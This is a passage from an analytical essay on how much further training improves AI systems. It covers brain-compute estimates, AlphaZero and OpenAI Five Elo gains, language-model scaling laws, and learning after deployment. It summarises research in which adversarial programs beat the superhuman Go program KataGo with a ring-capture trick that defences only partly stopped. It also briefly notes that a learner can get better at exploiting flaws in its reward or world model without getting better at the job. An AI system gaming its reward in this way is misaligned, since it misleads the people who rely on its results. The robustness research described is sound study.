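Cotra then assumed that computers would be less efficient than brains, probably by a factor of about 1,000, partly because many neural networks already needed far more data than a person encounters in a lifetime. That raises the total to 10²⁷ operations, which would take the same hardware about 32 years.

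Even with this adjustment, Cotra gave the lifetime anchor only 5 per cent of the weight in the forecast. One reason was that the anchor fit poorly with estimates of how large neural networks must be and how much training they need. For it to be right, a transformative network would have to be smaller than Cotra expected and learn from tasks lasting only seconds, and both seemed unlikely. Another reason was that several companies could already have afforded such a training run, and if it would have produced a transformative system, one of them would probably have done it.

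Byrnes objects that neither reason applies if the brain's algorithm is fundamentally different from today's neural networks. We could then infer little about it from the size and training those networks need, and no company could have run an algorithm that nobody had discovered. This is a good reply, but it depends on a premise that the essay adopts for the sake of argument. Most of the disagreement is about whether such an algorithm exists, not about the arithmetic.

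Byrnes also thinks the factor of 1,000 counts the same inefficiency twice. The estimate of 10¹⁵ operations per second is already for a computer doing a brain's work. At the efficiency he assumes for existing chips, that computer would use about 200 kilowatts, 10,000 times the brain's 20 watts. A further factor of 1,000 would raise the power to 200 megawatts.

His own guess is that engineers would eventually need fewer than 10²⁴ operations, because running an algorithm directly takes less computation than simulating the neurons that run it. For instance, a circuit of 30 neurons might only produce a steady rhythm, which a programmer could reproduce with one line of code for a sine wave.

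Developers now routinely use more than 10²⁴ operations to train a model. V4-Pro uses 49 billion of its weights for each token, and by the usual rule of six operations per active weight per token, its pretraining took about 10²⁵ operations, or ten human lifetimes' worth. So if Byrnes's premise is right, developers already have enough computing power but lack the algorithm.

### Thirty years in two weeks

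*Foom & Doom 1* allows a couple of weeks for training to adult level. Fitting thirty years, or about 10,960 days, into 14 days is a speed-up of roughly 780 times. At that rate, the average chess master's 11,000 hours of practice would take 14 hours.

The speed-up could come from running the system faster, from learning in parallel, or from both, such as ten copies each running 78 times faster. Combining the two works only if what the copies learn separately adds up to what one learner would have learned in sequence.

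A machine may need less than thirty years of experience. Byrnes points out that the smartest 15-year-olds already program better than most adults. Subtracting a third of those fifteen years for sleep leaves ten, and a machine would need to learn at only about 260 times human speed to fit ten years into two weeks.

The 2021 essay gives a more cautious example. DeepMind's AlphaStar, a program that plays the video game StarCraft, trained for 14 days and used about 10²³ operations. A run ten times as large on the same hardware would take 140 days, which is about 80 times faster than a human life. Making it 780 times faster would take about ten times more computing power or a more efficient algorithm, and the training would have to split across chips at least as well as AlphaStar's did.

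Communication between chips could prevent this. Byrnes cites a comparison by the research group AI Impacts implying that 2015 supercomputers could not pass messages fast enough to simulate a brain even at normal speed. He answers that most of the brain's connections are short. If 400 chips each simulated a cube of brain about 13.5 millimetres across, most signals would stay within one chip, and he calculates that the traffic between chips would be about a thousand times lower than the comparison assumed. He warns that the calculation is rough and that he is not an expert on parallel computing.

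The two-week estimate is hard to reconcile with Byrnes's suggestion that one gaming graphics chip might be enough. Such a chip performs very roughly 10¹⁵ operations per second, so on Cotra's figures it would match one brain at normal speed and take 30 years. It could finish in two weeks only if the algorithm needed about 780 times less computation than Cotra's figures imply. A larger cluster would make the two-week target much easier to reach.

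Faster chips would speed up learning only if experience arrived faster too. A computer can play video or present text at 780 times normal speed, but it cannot speed up a robot arm or a conversation with a person. If training required 20,000 consecutive hours with a real robot, it would take more than two years however fast the chips were. Byrnes thinks such a requirement is unlikely and expects videos, books and virtual worlds to supply nearly all the experience needed. The research on children gives some reason to doubt this, because taking part in conversations may be part of why they learn so efficiently. Fast language models could perhaps stand in for the people, though nobody knows whether a brain-like learner would benefit as much from them.

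A machine that reached adult level in two weeks and kept learning at the same pace would have 60 years of experience after four weeks and 300 years after twenty. How much better it would become depends on the shape of its learning curve. Under a power law with *α* at 0.3, going from 30 to 60 years of experience would cut the time it needs for a task by about 19 per cent, and going from 30 to 300 years would halve that time. Under an exponential curve, it might gain almost nothing. If it kept getting better at learning, as young children do, it could gain far more than either curve implies.

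## What game-playing programs gained from training past human level

The clearest examples of AI programs that kept improving past human level come from games. AlphaGo Zero, AlphaZero and OpenAI Five started with random play, overtook the best human players and continued training. How much they gained and why matters here because Byrnes's argument relies partly on AlphaZero.

### Search, self-play and update

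AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero learn through nearly the same loop, in which a search improves on the network's move probabilities and the network then learns from the search. The search runs 1,600 simulations per turn in AlphaGo Zero and 800 in AlphaZero. Each simulation follows one line of play until it reaches a position the search has not yet examined. The network predicts the result from there, and the search adds the prediction to a running average, *Q*, for each move along the line.

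Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, give the rule for choosing which line to follow. In each position, the simulation takes the move with the highest value of

Q + c × P × √T / (1 + N)

Here *P* is the network's probability for the move, *N* is how many times the search has tried it, *T* is the total number of tries for all moves in that position, and *c* is a constant. Suppose *c* is 1 and *T* is 100. A move with a probability of 0.5, 80 tries and an average of 0.10 scores 0.16. A less obvious move with a probability of 0.1, 4 tries and an average of 0.05 scores 0.25, so the next simulation tries that one. If it leads to good positions, its average rises and the search tries it more often.

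After the last simulation, the program favours the moves with the most visits, and a later update trains the network to predict those visit counts. The network's first guess in a similar position is then closer to the result of a 1,600-simulation search, so the next search starts from a better guess and can find even better moves.

This loop uses no human games. To test the effect of this, the AlphaGo Zero team trained a second network of the same design to predict the moves of human experts. The second network played better at first and remained better at predicting human moves, but the self-taught program was beating it within 24 hours of training. Programs that start from human games can also reach superhuman level. AlphaGo Master, a related program that first learned to imitate people and then trained through self-play, beat top professionals 60–0 in online games.

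### How to read an Elo rating

Researchers usually plot progress in games on the Elo scale, which turns the difference between two ratings into an expected score:

expected score of A = 1 / (1 + 10^((rating of B − rating of A) / 400))

A win counts as 1 and a draw as a half. A player rated 200 points higher should score about 76 per cent, one rated 400 points higher 91 per cent, and one rated 800 points higher 99 per cent. AlphaGo Zero's final rating was 5,185 with search and 3,055 when it simply played the network's first choice, so search still added 2,130 points.

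Most Elo curves flatten when plotted against hours of training, which can happen even if each doubling of training adds the same number of points. A program that gains 100 points per doubling gains 100 between the first hour and the second, but needs two more hours for the next 100 and four more for the 100 after that. Returns are diminishing only if the gain per doubling falls.

Strong chess players draw so often that even a large improvement produces few extra wins. Silver and colleagues note in the AlphaZero paper that this compresses the rating scale.

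### How much the three programs gained

After 3 hours of training, AlphaGo Zero captured stones greedily, much like a human beginner. After 36 hours it had crossed the human range and overtaken AlphaGo Lee, the version that had beaten the champion Lee Sedol 4–1 in 2016. After 72 hours it beat AlphaGo Lee 100–0.

AlphaGo Zero would have been unlikely to win 100–0 unless its true chance of winning each game was above about 97 per cent, which corresponds to a lead of at least 600 Elo points. Doubling the training time from 36 to 72 hours therefore added roughly 600 points or more. A second run lasted 40 days, or 3.7 further doublings, and finished 1,446 points above AlphaGo Lee. Those further doublings added at most about 225 points each on average, even though the second run also used a network twice as deep.

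AlphaZero passed Stockfish, a champion chess program already much stronger than any person, after 300,000 of its 700,000 training updates. In the final match it won 28 games and drew 72, which put it about 100 Elo points ahead. That is a gain of about 80 points for each doubling of the number of updates after it passed Stockfish. In shogi it passed the champion program Elmo after 110,000 updates and finished about 400 points ahead, or about 150 per doubling. In Go it finished about 70 points above a version of AlphaGo Zero trained for three days.

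| Run | Time to pass a strong opponent | Length of run | Amount of self-play | Elo gain per later doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero, smaller network | 36 hours (AlphaGo Lee) | 3 days | 4.9 million games | 600 or more |
| AlphaGo Zero, larger network | – | 40 days | 29 million games | at most about 225 |
| AlphaZero, chess | 4 hours (Stockfish) | 9 hours | 44 million games | about 80 |
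| AlphaZero, shogi | under 2 hours (Elmo) | 12 hours | 24 million games | about 150 |
| AlphaZero, Go | 8 hours (AlphaGo Lee) | 34 hours | 21 million games | 300 or more |
| OpenAI Five, Dota 2 | 5 weeks (team of commentators) | 10 months | 45,000 years of play | up to 400 |

The gains in the last column are rough estimates from match results. The matches allowed more thinking time than the tests during training. AlphaZero's engineers also cut the learning rate three times during training, which can raise performance by itself.

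The time a program takes to overtake an opponent depends on the opponent's strength as well as the game's difficulty. Shogi has far more possible positions than chess, about 10⁷¹ against 10⁴⁷ according to the textbook *Learning to Play* (2026), yet AlphaZero overtook the best shogi program in half the time it needed to overtake the best chess program. This is probably because shogi programs had only recently begun to beat human champions, while chess programs had been improving beyond human level for twenty years.

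Longer training kept helping in all these games, but further gains took much more of it. A program that gains 225 points beats its previous version in nearly four games out of five. Even if AlphaGo Zero had continued to gain that much each time its training doubled, another 1,000 points would have taken about 22 times as much training. On the same hardware, the 40-day run would have taken more than two years.

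### OpenAI Five

Dota 2 is a video game in which two teams of five fight over a map that each team can only partly see. OpenAI's program makes around 20,000 decisions in a game, which lasts about 45 minutes. It learned by self-play but did not search ahead.

*Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) lists the major matches its program played. The training run began on June 30, 2018. Five weeks later the program won two of three games against a team of commentators, but later in August it lost to professionals at The International, the game's main championship. It then won ten games in a row against three professional teams between October and February, and beat the world champions, OG, 2–0 in April 2019. The program took eight months to improve from the level of strong players to that of the world champions, much longer than the five weeks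 it took to reach the first level from nothing.

OpenAI (2019) attributes the improvement after The International to "training for longer", which multiplied the computation by eight. The April version won 99.9 per cent of its games against the August one, equivalent to about 1,200 Elo points, or 400 per doubling of computation. This figure is probably too high, because OpenAI tested both versions on the latest release of the game, which the August version had never played. OpenAI had also enlarged the network from 44 million weights to 157 million just after The International, and later gave it new information and actions.

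They then trained a new network, Rerun, using the final design from the start. Rerun took two months and about a fifth of the computation, and it won more than 98 per cent of its games against the ten-month version, which had levelled off at a lower skill. In this case, starting afresh with a better design improved play more than training with five times as much computation.

### Hours of training and decades of research

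AI took far longer to cross the human range when progress came from successive inventions. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) puts the time from beginner to superhuman play at about 49 years. Human ratings run from about 800 to 2,882, so programs gained around 42 points a year on average. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (2020) gives more than 30 years for Go, and Korzekwa (2020) gives about 21 for StarCraft. But according to AI Impacts (2020), AI took only three years to go from the level of an untrained person to that of a trained one in ImageNet, a test of recognising objects in photographs.

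Some people who had expected AI to pass through the human range almost at once changed their minds after seeing these histories. The essay *Where the Falling Einstein Meets the Rising Mouse* describes how its author did so after seeing how gradually chess programs had improved.

The 49 years for chess include the time people needed to invent better methods and build faster computers, whereas AlphaZero's four hours of training began after that work was finished. If researchers find a brain-like algorithm more or less complete, the training run is the better guide to how fast it will cross the human range. If they find it piece by piece, and each version is useful, the longer history is more relevant.

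AlphaZero also needed a great deal of hardware to overtake Stockfish in four hours. DeepMind used 5,000 of Google's specialised AI chips to play the games and 64 newer ones to update the network. AlphaZero played about 19 million games before it overtook Stockfish. One of the older chips would have needed more than two years to play that many, and a person playing ten a day would need over 5,000 years. OpenAI used up to 1,536 graphics chips to update its network and a similar number to run it during games.

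### What made games favourable

These programs could simulate their games perfectly. AlphaGo Zero's engineers supplied the exact rules, so its search could always compute the position a move would lead to. A chess program can also try a terrible move, lose, and start again, and the only cost is electricity.

The score is equally exact. The rules decide who won, so no judge has to understand the moves, and they work as reliably for two superhuman programs as for two beginners. Learning from the final result was harder in Dota because it came so long after most decisions, so OpenAI added smaller rewards for things such as collecting gold and killing enemies. In a small test without these extra rewards, the program still learned to beat a simple scripted opponent, but much more slowly.

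Self-play also kept the opponent close to the learner's level, because the two improved together. A player learns little from losing every game to a world champion or from always beating beginners. OpenAI Five trained against its latest version in 80 per cent of its games and against older versions in the rest.

Millions of easily generated games were enough only because the games were narrow. OpenAI Five used 17 of Dota's 117 characters. When OpenAI tried a pool of 25, the program reached about the 95th percentile of players with the new characters, but it was not improving fast enough to reach professional level before the match with OG.

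### Attacks on superhuman Go programs

A program that plays very well on average can still have serious weaknesses. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a program to beat KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program. Their attacker played against fixed copies of KataGo and used KataGo's network to predict its replies. With about 14 per cent of the computation used to train KataGo, it won 97 per cent of games against a version that searched deeply enough to be superhuman.

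The attacker loses to amateurs at Go. It gets KataGo to form a large ring of stones and then captures the ring. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99 per cent until shortly before the capture, often until one move before. More search helped only somewhat. KataGo still lost 72 per cent of 50 games when it examined ten million positions per move, which can take over an hour on a powerful home computer.

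One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned the trick from the game records and won more than 90 per cent of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot. He also won after giving it nine free stones. KataGo beats professionals, amateurs beat the attacker, and the attacker beats KataGo. An Elo rating cannot represent such results because it ranks all players on a single scale.

KataGo's developers responded by starting a small share of its self-play games from positions like these. The original attack stopped working, but Wang and colleagues trained it further and it won 47 per cent of games against the updated program. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, then tested three defences:

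- KataGo's developers continued the special training and added new positions. A new attacker still won 56 per cent of games against the May 2024 version, even with very deep search.
- The researchers alternated attack and defence for nine rounds. The final defender beat almost all the earlier attacks, but a new attacker that used under 5 per cent of its computation won 81 per cent of games at a moderate search depth.
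- They trained a Go program with a different kind of network, a vision transformer. It lost 78 per cent of games to an adapted attacker.

The defences did make attacks harder. For example, the new attacker in the nine-round experiment won only 4 per cent of games when the defender searched eight times as many positions, although another attacker did much better. The researchers think a larger and more varied set of attacks might eventually make a Go program secure.

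Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play causes the weakness. An opponent identical to the learner has the same blind spots and never exploits them, so more games of the same kind may not reveal the problem. A person can learn to avoid the ring after a short explanation.

KataGo's weights stayed fixed while the attacker trained against it. The results are therefore evidence about the limits of longer training, but much weaker evidence about systems that keep learning during use. The researchers suggested updating a defender during an attack but did not test this.

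OpenAI Five held up better, losing only 42 of 7,257 games when OpenAI let the public play it for four days. But people had little time to look for weaknesses, and nobody trained a program to find them. OpenAI's *More on Dota 2* (2017) reports that over more than 1,000 games at an event, players found three kinds of trick that beat an earlier one-on-one Dota bot, which a leading professional had called unbeatable.

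### Work without these conditions

Berner and colleagues expect their methods to work for any two-team contest that developers can simulate in hundreds of thousands of copies at once. Some useful work is fairly similar to such a contest. For example, a proof checker marks a formal proof as strictly as the rules score a game, and attempts take little compute. But a list of theorems does not get harder as the learner improves, so developers have to find a steady supply of problems that the system can solve sometimes but not always.

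Founding a company meets almost none of the conditions for this kind of training. No simulator can show how customers would have reacted to a different price, the founder cannot replay the first year, and feedback is slow. OpenAI warned that its method needs an amount of experience that can be impractical to collect outside a game or simulation. It partly got around this limit by training a robotic hand in simulation to turn a block, which the hand then did in reality.

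Judging the results may also become harder above human level. When people's ratings provide the reward, the raters may fail to recognise an answer better than their own, or may reward a convincing mistake. A system could then level off near human level. AlphaZero did not have this problem because the rules of the game determined who won.

A brain-like learner might get around some of this by imagining the consequences of its actions, as people do when they plan. But AlphaZero searched with the real rules of chess, whereas a founder's mental model of the market is partly wrong. Practice inside a faulty model can make a learner better at exploiting the model's errors without making it better at the job.

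## What longer training gives a language model

During pretraining, a language model learns from a stock of text and cannot generate its own training data as AlphaZero did by playing chess against itself. Developers can add more text, repeat the text they have, or move on to reinforcement learning, but each option has diminishing returns.

### A scaling law

Researchers measure progress in pretraining by loss, which is the average negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gives to each correct next token in text it hasn't seen. A model that gave every correct token a probability of one half would have a loss of 0.69. A loss of zero is impossible on ordinary text, because nobody can know for certain how a sentence will continue.

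In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained more than 400 models of different sizes on different amounts of text. This formula, an example of a scaling law, fitted their losses well:

loss = 1.69 + 406 / N^0.34 + 411 / D^0.28

*N* is the number of weights and *D* the number of training tokens. The 1.69 is the minimum loss, set by the unpredictability of the text itself. The other two terms are the extra loss from having a finite model and finite data.

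The paper's largest model, Chinchilla, had 70 billion weights and trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. The formula gives it a loss of about 1.94, the sum of a constant 1.69, a model-size term of 0.08 and a data term of 0.16. Doubling the data multiplies the data term by 2^(−0.28), or about 0.82, so the first doubling lowers the loss by 0.029 and the second by 0.024. Halving the data term takes about 12 times as much text. With unlimited text, this model's loss would still be 1.77, because only a larger model can reduce the model-size term.

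The exact exponent is uncertain. When Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues at the research group Epoch AI refitted Hoffmann's data in 2024, they got a data exponent of about 0.37, which would mean that each doubling of the training text cuts the data term by more than a fifth. The constants also vary with the text and the model's design. If Hoffmann's constants applied to DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash, training it on 40 per cent more text than V4-Flash would have lowered the loss by only about 0.006.

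Developers have already used much of the benefit of longer training. Hoffmann's results imply that training on about 20 tokens per weight reaches a given loss with the least compute. *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* (Patel and Han, 2026) reports that companies train their leading models on up to 100 times more data than this ratio implies for models of that size. A small model trained for a long time is cheaper to run than a large one with the same loss.

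### What lower loss has meant for abilities

A scaling law predicts loss, which users do not care about directly. The best public record of how loss relates to what they do care about is OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, which its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published in November 2026. It gives the losses of OpenAI's models on a sample of the company's own code. According to Lockwood's *GPT 4.5*, a member of the GPT-4.5 team considered this code their best test because it is not on the internet, so a model cannot have memorised it.

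GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT, had a loss of about 0.99 and could hold a fluent conversation. GPT-4, at 0.91, could usefully reason step by step. According to Pachocki, a model began producing groundbreaking results on open problems in mathematics at a loss of about 0.76.

These differences mean that the typical probability the model gave to the correct next token (the geometric mean) rose from 37 per cent to 40 and then 47. Because most tokens are easy, a small change in the average can hide large changes in the few that matter. For example, if one token in a thousand is the crucial step of an argument, and a model goes from giving it a 10 per cent chance to giving it 50, the model's average loss falls by only 0.0016.

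Pachocki expects smaller reductions in loss to bring larger gains in ability as models approach the floor, but nobody knows where the floor is for this code. He also acknowledges that it was not clear in advance which abilities would appear at which loss. The link between loss and ability may not be causal. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz accepts that the jump in mathematics happened, but points out that everything else about the models was improving at the same time.

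### Repeating the data

Longer training requires more text, and the supply of new human writing grows slowly. A developer who runs out can train the model on the same text again, and each full pass through the text is called an epoch.

Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues measured the value of repetition in 2023 by training about 400 models, the largest with 9 billion weights. Up to four epochs were almost as good as the same amount of new text. After that the value of each pass declined roughly exponentially. Their formula for the equivalent amount of new text is

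D′ = U × [1 + 15.4 × (1 − e^(−R/15.4))]

where *U* is the amount of distinct text and *R* is the number of repeats after the first pass. Four epochs are worth 3.7 times the original text and forty epochs only about 15 times. However long training continues, the total never exceeds 16.4 times.

Developers can therefore train many times on a small, carefully filtered collection or use a larger collection of lower average quality. Patel and Han report that the larger collection works better when the small one would have to be repeated for dozens of epochs. They add that large models have enough spare capacity to learn from the useful parts of mediocre text.

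The limit on repetition depends on the training method. In 2025, Konwoo Kim and colleagues trained small models on a fixed set of 200 million tokens, with no limit on computation. They penalised large weights about 30 times more strongly than usual, which discourages memorisation, and combined the predictions of several separately trained models. Together these changes matched the loss of a standard method with about five times as much data. Models can also generate new training text. Patel and Han did not test how far this extends the supply of data, but they see it as crucial to whether pretraining keeps improving.

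The programmer Simon Willison (2024) quotes an OpenAI researcher who observed that models with enough weights, trained for long enough on the same dataset, nearly all end up at the same point. On this view, longer training brings a model closer to the limit of what it can learn from its data.

### How reinforcement learning levels off

Reinforcement learning does not run out of text in the same way, since the model produces its own attempts. Devvrit Khatri and colleagues studied how far it can go in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025), using more than 400,000 hours of time on graphics chips. Their models practised mathematics problems with checkable answers, and the researchers tracked the share of attempts that succeeded on a separate set of problems. The results followed an S-shaped curve:

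R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

*R₀* is the success rate before this training, *A* is the ceiling, *C* is the computation used so far and *B* sets how steeply the curve rises. *C_mid* is the computation at which the model has made half of its eventual gain. If *B* is 1, the model has made 91 per cent of the gain when computation reaches ten times *C_mid*, and 99 per cent when it reaches a hundred times. The team fitted the curve to the first half of a 100,000 chip-hour run on a model with 8 billion weights, and the curve closely predicted the second half.

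Some changes to the method, such as the order in which the model saw the problems and the way the program averaged and normalised rewards, affected only how quickly the model approached its ceiling. Using a different rule for turning rewards into updates, letting the model write longer solutions, and using larger batches each raised the ceiling.

Rounding was one cause of a low ceiling. The software that generated answers and the software that calculated updates produced slightly different probabilities for the same token. Using greater numerical precision in the network's last layer raised the ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61, a gain that more training with the less precise version would not have achieved.

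The starting model mattered too. A much larger model had a higher ceiling and passed the smaller model's final performance using a sixth of the reinforcement learning compute. Some methods that looked better in short runs had lower ceilings, so a developer who tests only short runs can choose a method that does worse in long ones.

The ceiling applies to a particular model, method and set of problems. Any success-rate curve must flatten eventually, because the rate cannot exceed 100 per cent. A model that has levelled off on one set may still improve on harder problems. But the experiments are evidence against a simple version of the argument for longer learning, that a system improving under reinforcement learning only needs more time.

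### New abilities or sharper old ones

Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning teaches a model anything that pretraining had not. Yang Yue and colleagues tested this in 2025 by giving models many attempts at each problem and counting the problem as solved if any attempt was right. Models trained with reinforcement learning did better than their pretrained versions when each had one attempt, but the pretrained versions usually solved more problems when each had a few hundred.

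For example, suppose a pretrained model solves one problem 30 per cent of the time and a harder one 1 per cent of the time. Reinforcement learning raises the first rate to 90 per cent but reduces the second to zero, because the model now always tries the approach that usually earns a reward. Its average success rate on single attempts rises from 15.5 to 45 per cent. But the pretrained model had a 92 per cent chance of solving the harder problem at least once in 256 attempts, while the newly trained model has no chance of solving it.

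Mingjie Liu and colleagues at Nvidia suspected that earlier training runs had been too short and too narrow. In *ProRL* (2025), they trained a model with 1.5 billion weights for more than 2,000 updates on 136,000 problems in mathematics, programming, science, logic puzzles and following instructions. To keep the model exploring, they penalised it for moving too far from a reference copy of itself, which they periodically replaced with a newer one. The trained model solved some types of puzzle that the original had failed on every attempt, and it improved most where the original was weak. On some mathematics problems that the original already handled well, longer training narrowed the range of what the model could solve, much as Yue's team had found.

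Two other experiments suggest when reinforcement learning produces new abilities. Lifan Yuan and colleagues (2025) taught a model a set of invented operations on strings of letters, then used reinforcement learning to train it on combinations of two. The model learned to solve some longer combinations it had never practised. Reinforcement learning on single operations did not have this effect. In late 2025, Charlie Zhang and colleagues built artificial reasoning tasks so they knew exactly what pretraining had covered. Reinforcement learning added abilities when the problems were slightly beyond what the model could already do, but added little when they were too easy or too hard, or when pretraining had not covered the basics.

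These findings are compatible. Reinforcement learning can reward only successes that occur, so it starts with problems the model sometimes solves and can extend to harder ones if the difficulty rises gradually. Pachocki emphasises the starting point and describes this stage as eliciting abilities that pretraining has already created. In practice, the difference between eliciting an ability and creating one matters less than it seems. A proof that a pretrained model would write once in a billion attempts is useless, so training that raises the rate to one in two has, for most purposes, produced a new ability. However, the experiments used small models and do not show how far the process can go in the largest ones.

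### How long a run should last

Even where longer training helps, starting later may help more. If a developer wants the best possible model by a fixed date, a longer run allows more time for computation but has to start earlier, with worse chips and algorithms and probably a smaller budget.

Let *d* be the length of the run and *g* the rate at which new runs improve, so that a run starting one year later progresses e^g times faster. If a run keeps the methods and hardware it starts with, the total it achieves by the fixed date is proportional to

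d × e^(−gd)

The derivative is e^(−gd) × (1 − gd), which is zero when *d* = 1/*g*. With tenfold improvement a year, *g* is the natural logarithm of 10, or 2.3, and the best run length is 0.43 years, about five months. Fourfold improvement a year gives nearly nine months, and hundredfold gives less than three. Faster progress in design therefore shortens the best run length.

Jaime Sevilla and colleagues at Epoch AI used this reasoning in *The Longest Training Run* (2022) and concluded that runs would probably last less than 14 or 15 months. That limit corresponds to a combined improvement in hardware and algorithms of about 2.3-fold a year. Tenfold a year is a reasonable round number if growing budgets are included. Epoch AI has estimated that the computation used in leading training runs grew four- to fivefold a year, while algorithms became about three times as efficient each year.

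Missing the best length reduces a run's gains only slightly. At tenfold improvement, a 100-day run achieves about 91 per cent as much as a five-month run. GPT-4 trained for a similar time, 90 to 100 days on about 25,000 chips, according to leaked data in Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*. Companies also need their chips for other work. According to Transformer, a run of 10²⁷ operations would probably have occupied around half of OpenAI's chips for three months in 2025, which Josh You of Epoch AI called "pretty irresponsible."

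The calculation assumes that a training run cannot adopt improvements after it starts. A system that moved to faster chips while it kept learning would lose less by starting early. But changing the system's design midway is harder, and OpenAI got a better Dota program by training again from scratch.

### How much recent progress came from longer runs

Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculate that OpenAI's pretraining loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026, and by about 0.156 a year afterwards. OpenAI's models still improved greatly during the slower period. Mowshowitz concludes that from 2023 to late 2025 nearly all of OpenAI's progress came from training after pretraining, as it taught models to reason at length.

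In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan, published the equivalent losses for the company's models and noted that such figures leave out reinforcement learning. *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), from the Chinese AI publication 机器之心, lists the values from his charts, including scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one scale.

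| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.761 | 176.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 0.237 | 179.4 |
| Anthropic's internal model, November 2026 | 0.225 | 186.3 |

The two companies used different test text, so their losses are not comparable. OpenAI's o1 scored 15.5 points higher than GPT-4o, although both had the same pretraining loss. OpenAI said it trained o3 with about ten times as much compute as o1, and o3 scored another 6.5 points higher. The comparison between o1 and o3 is the table's closest test of longer reinforcement learning, though other parts of the training may have changed too.

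The spread of this kind of training may explain more than one acceleration in AI progress. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best capability scores began rising nearly twice as fast in April 2024, around the time reasoning models appeared. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a pseudonymous writer argues that this acceleration was specific to OpenAI, and that Anthropic had a similar one in late 2025, perhaps because it adopted large-scale reinforcement learning later. If so, each company's faster improvement came from a new training method as well as from more training.

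The faster fall in loss during 2026 needs a different explanation. Pachocki attributes it mostly to long-term research and investment in computing power, with a smaller contribution from AI doing some of the work. To produce the same fall, longer training alone would have needed far more data. If the floor for OpenAI's code is 0.6 and, generously, the whole remaining gap comes from a shortage of data, Hoffmann's exponent implies that going from 0.9 to 0.76 would take about nine times as much new text, or more if the floor is higher.

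Some of the acceleration could also come from the measurement. Mowshowitz reports that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects this, but Mowshowitz doubts it. Anthropic's losses, measured on different text, also fell faster in 2026, which makes it less likely that measurement explains all of the acceleration. Capability scores did not speed up to match the faster fall in OpenAI's loss. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) describes a tentative explanation from the evaluation organisation METR, which is that models differ in how well they use additional output, such as longer reasoning.

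The strongest evidence against longer pretraining as the main cause of the gains is a disclosure by Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's chief architect, reported by 机器之心. He said that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that were the most capable at the time, each took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, often far fewer. That limit is less than five times the total used to train GPT-4 in 2022. Under Hoffmann's law, five times the computation, divided sensibly between a larger model and more text, reduces the part of the loss above the floor by only about 22 per cent. Kaplan says that better algorithms have driven most of the gains, and that a developer might stay at the frontier without exceeding 10²⁶ operations in one run.

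Better data, like better algorithms, give a model more ability for the same computation. Patel and Han trained small models with every combination of one year's methods and another year's dataset, from 2019 to 2025. Improved data made training 12 times as efficient, and improved models made it 3.7 times as efficient, though they warn that filtering data may matter less for large models. Magic's *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* reports that a model trained with about 10²³ operations predicted solutions to unseen mathematics problems better than DeepSeek's V4-Pro, which was trained with roughly a hundred times as much computation. Magic chose the test, and a model with more mathematics in its training data would have an advantage on it.

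A count of the operations in one training run leaves out the experiments that came before it and any text that other models generated for it. In 2024, for example, Understanding AI's *It's the end of pretraining as we know it* relayed a report that Anthropic had trained a large model, Claude 3.5 Opus, but instead of releasing it had used it to improve the smaller Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Some of a small run's apparent efficiency may therefore come from a larger run.

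McCandlish's figure also suggests that these runs were fairly short. On 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips, each about three times as fast as the chips that trained GPT-4, 10²⁶ operations would take around 40 days. With tenfold improvement a year, a 40-day run achieves about 53 per cent of the effective computation of a five-month run ending on the same date. Extending the run to five months would therefore less than double the effective computation, and even if all of the extra computation were used to train on new text, the data term would shrink by only about 16 per cent.

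## How a deployed model can keep learning

Developers can train a language model for longer before release, and they can also change its weights while it is in use. They can train it on its users' reactions, on a document it is reading, or on its own attempts at a single problem. Most of these methods bring small or temporary gains, but training on a single problem has produced some results better than any person has achieved.

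### Training on live users

The coding company Cursor trains its models on data from its customers' editors. It began with Tab, a model that suggests code as a programmer types. According to RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* (2025), Tab handled more than 400 million requests a day, and Cursor used each accepted or rejected suggestion as feedback.

Cursor now does something similar with Composer, which carries out larger tasks such as editing files and running commands. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) describes the process. Cursor collects billions of tokens from sessions with the current version and turns users' reactions into rewards. It then updates all the model's weights, runs the new version through a set of coding tests, and releases it if it has not become significantly worse. The cycle takes about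 five hours, so nearly all the data comes from the version being updated, which makes reinforcement learning more reliable.

Cursor measured the gains by giving different users different versions of Composer 1.5. With the newly trained version, edits stayed in users' code 2.28 per cent more often, users sent 3.13 per cent fewer dissatisfied replies, and responses came 10.3 per cent faster. These product improvements are useful but small, and they don't show that Composer learned to do anything new.

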